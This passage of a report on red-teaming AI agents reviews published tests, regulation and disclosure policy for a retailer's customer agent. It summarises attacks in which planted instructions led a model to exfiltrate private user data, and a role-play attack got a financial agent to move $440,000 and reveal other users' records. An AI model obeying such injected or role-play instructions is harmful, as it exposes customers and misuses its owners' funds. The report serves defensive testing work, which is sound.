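By October 2024, Microsoft's team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that attacks on the whole system often work best. In one operation, the team discovered a product's internal functions by prompting it in a less common language. It then planted instructions that made the model write a program that ran those functions and sent out private user data. In another, a video-processing product contained an outdated component with a well-known flaw, which could have given an attacker access to internal resources.

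Microsoft tests its own products and chooses which cases to publish. It has little reason to exaggerate its products' weaknesses, so the individual cases are credible. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many of the products had serious flaws, and five case studies aren't enough to work out a failure rate. Deutsch gives no failure rates for Parloa's agents either, and Parloa has an interest in presenting its agents as safe.

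Palo Alto Networks sells an automated attack tool and used it on a financial assistant it had built itself. *Beyond Jailbreaks* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) reports a risk score of 11 out of 100 from a standard library of attacks and 71 from a scan that first examined the assistant's tools. The scores aren't counts of findings, and the company gives no formula for them, so the higher score doesn't mean that the scan found more than six times as many problems or that the assistant was more than six times as dangerous.

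What happened in the tests is better evidence than the scores. The standard attack library never got the agent to produce harmful content, but it always extracted the system prompt. The second scan showed that the agent could run any database query it received. On the fifth attempt, an attack presented as a film role-play got the agent to move $440,000 across 88 wallets, which the company confirmed in the logs. Another attack obtained the balances and transaction histories of three other users.

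Information about the agent's tools probably helped the scan, but Palo Alto Networks also credits persistent attempts that adapted to the agent's replies. The comparison can't separate these two effects. A person reading the list of tools would also have noticed, without a scanner, that a customer-facing agent could run any database query.

Milliman, a consulting firm, built an agent and had DeepKeep, a security company, attack it. DeepKeep reported nine findings, but the count is a poor summary because two of them describe the agent adding a column to a database table, and another is only that it gave a weather report for a region it wasn't supposed to cover. In the finding labelled "financial loss", the agent told a user it had added a free night, but Milliman doesn't report a booking record that confirms this.

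Milliman then tested DeepKeep's firewall on the agent, using it to check only incoming user messages. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, which met the agreed targets. If each attack independently has a 6% chance of getting through, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries. DeepKeep also had a commercial interest in both results, since finding many weaknesses makes the firewall look necessary and blocking most attacks makes it look effective. Larkfield should have one company attack its agent and another supply the defence.

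### Pressure on the testers

Testers describe problems in interviews that companies' own reports tend to omit. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming for AI or work closely with it. Testing usually began after the developers had finished the software, and sometimes just before release, when repairs were expensive. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester said that managers ordered the team to stop after it got into the systems behind a weather service.

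An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. Most of the interviewees worked on harmful content, and Ren and colleagues found them through social networks and personal recommendations, so the interviews can't show how common such pressure is. Even so, Larkfield would be wise to have its testers report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

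The choice of measures can also distort testing. In a second interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners stressed attack success rate, coverage and diversity, none of which measures how much harm a failure does. A team could do well on all three by finding many ways to make Larkfield's agent recite recipes, yet miss the one way to make it pay out money.

### Programs against people

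Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, report the largest difference in favour of programs. They work for Dreadnode, which sells automated testing. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on the company's security puzzles. People who used automation on a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

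Much of this gap may come from effort and skill. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. People who write an attack program have probably decided to persist, and may already be better attackers. Mulla and colleagues partly used the number of requests to decide which sessions were automated, so people who gave up quickly went into the manual group. They acknowledge that people chose automation for different puzzles than those they solved by hand. Still, one program succeeded on its 614th try, long after most people would have stopped.

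Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that human attackers succeeded every time on a selected set of defences and scenarios, while their search program succeeded 69% of the time. But the human result combines the efforts of more than 500 competition participants, so a company that hires two testers can't expect to match it.

Attack programs have also improved since then. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its program GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than human attackers in scenarios from Gray Swan's competition on planted instructions. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't make the program better than people in general. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own program, so an independent test would be more convincing.

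The commercial tools available to ordinary deployers may be much weaker. Ren and colleagues asked 15 practitioners about automated tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a tool finds nothing, either the agent resisted or the tool never reached the weakness. Larkfield can find out which by planting a known fault in the staging copy, such as a lookup with its ownership check removed, and seeing whether the tool detects it.

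People are still better at working out what would hurt the company, combining weaknesses in different parts of the system and judging unclear cases. Programs are better at trying hundreds of variations and repeating them after each change. *CART* found that a model that writes good attacks may be a poor judge of the results, so different models should do the two jobs, with people checking a sample.

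### Standards and official advice

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, provides a shared vocabulary. A tester can use it to classify an attack as an indirect prompt injection that compromised privacy. The taxonomy describes attacks and defences but doesn't require anyone to run a test.

OWASP's guidance is closer to a work plan. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, how a company has built it into a product, the infrastructure, and behaviour in use. Its *AI Testing Guide* (2025) contains individual test cases. OWASP's top ten risks for AI agents are categories such as hijacked goals, misused tools and abused identities. Testing one example from each category would leave most of Larkfield's system untested, because a general list can't include Larkfield's rules about which customers may see which orders.

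Governments mostly offer advice too. The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for security testing before deployment, recommends independent testers, and treats a major update as a new version that needs testing again. Compliance is voluntary, although the code uses the word "shall". Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to test whether an agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, and to keep monitoring it after launch.

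Such advice becomes binding if a contract requires it. For example, a large retailer could insist that Parloa follow OWASP's guide. A regulator or court might also consider published advice when deciding whether a company's precautions were reasonable.

### Duties that come with the data

Binding duties depend mainly on the data a company holds and the business it is in.

| Text | Who has to comply | What they must test | How often |
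|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that process personal data | Whether their security measures work | Regularly, with no fixed interval |
| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Most EU financial firms | Systems that support critical or important functions | At least once a year |
| DORA, advanced tests | Financial firms chosen by their regulators | Live systems, using attacks modelled on real threats | Normally at least every three years |
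| FTC Safeguards Rule | US financial businesses that the FTC supervises | Key safeguards, with penetration tests and vulnerability assessments unless effective continuous monitoring is in place | Penetration tests yearly; vulnerability assessments every six months and after material changes |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle payment card data | Internal and external defences, with another test after repairs | Normally yearly and after significant changes |

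None of these texts specifically requires a test for prompt injection. GDPR lets the company choose the method, as long as its security is appropriate to the risk. If an agent can read thousands of customers' addresses, it would be hard to justify leaving the agent out of a test of those customers' data security. The UK's version of Article 32 has the same requirement, so the requirement applies to Larkfield.

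The FTC's definition of a financial institution includes a retailer that issues its own credit card, but not one that only accepts other companies' cards. Businesses that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the specific testing schedule.

PCI DSS is an industry standard that card companies and banks enforce through contracts. Its requirements for a retailer depend on how the retailer takes payments. If Larkfield's payment company handles all the card numbers, and the agent can only request a refund by order number, much of the standard may not apply to the agent. Larkfield could comply fully and still pay improper refunds, because these need not expose any card data.

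These rules also protect only some of the information Larkfield wants to keep secret. GDPR covers Ben's address and refund history but not the £80 refund ceiling, which isn't personal data. Larkfield has a commercial reason to test whether the agent reveals the ceiling, but none of the texts in the table requires that test.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. An agent that only answers delivery questions and handles refunds would normally fall outside this category, but one that decides which customers may pay in instalments could fall within it.

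The article requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. This wording does not clearly cover a verified customer who lies to get a refund, since that customer is authorised to use the system.

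Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 doesn't mention red teaming, and neither article sets a minimum number of attacks to try or a maximum share that may succeed.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

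Other parts of the Act already apply. According to SRLabs, duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and transparency duties on 2 August 2026. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The company that provides the model must do this testing, which can't show whether Larkfield's order lookup checks who owns an order.

### Outsiders who find a weakness

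An outsider who tests a live agent without permission takes a legal risk. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by gaining access to data on a computer when they know they aren't authorised. Good intentions don't count as authorisation. In the US, under the Department of Justice's 2022 policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

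SRLabs found the debugging mode during an unsolicited review of a public system. The operator fixed the fault before publication, but another operator might have called the police. Eurostar's dispute with Pen Test Partners shows that reporting a fault can go badly even when the company has a programme for receiving reports.

A company can reduce the risk by publishing a disclosure policy with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy. A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports. The policy should specify which systems people may test, what they may do, where to send reports, how soon the company will reply and when the finder may publish.

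Policies written for ordinary software may not specify whether an agent that can be persuaded to break a refund rule has a security flaw or is merely a chatbot behaving badly. Larkfield could pay for any attack that produces an improper refund or reveals another customer's record, and exclude odd replies that lead to neither. Because a model's replies vary, Larkfield should ask finders how many times they tried an attack and how many attempts worked. Its fraud team also needs to know which accounts belong to registered testers, or it may close them during a test.

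A safe harbour covers only what the company can promise. Larkfield can't make promises for the model's vendor, the payment company or a prosecutor, so its policy should tell testers not to test other companies' systems.

The rules also have to protect customers. If a researcher opens Ben's real record to prove it can be done, Larkfield may have a personal data breach. Larkfield would then have to notify the regulator within 72 hours under GDPR, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Larkfield can avoid this by giving each registered tester two accounts with invented orders. The tester can try to read one account's orders while logged in to the other, and a success would prove that the same attack could expose Ben's record.
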